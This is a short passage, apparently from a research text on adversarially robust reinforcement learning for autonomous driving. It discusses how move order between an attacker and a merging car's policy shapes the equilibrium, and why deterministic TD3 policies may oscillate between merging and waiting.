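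The best policy can depend on whether the attacker moves before or after it. At a temperature of 10, the merging car waits every time if the attacker responds to its policy. If the attacker has to commit first, it gains nothing against a policy that always waits, so it returns to ordinary traffic, where merging is the better choice. The equilibrium policy then merges at random about 40% of the time. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that such games may have no equilibrium in which both sides stick to one behaviour. TD3 learns only one action for each situation, so alternating updates could keep switching the policy between merging and waiting.
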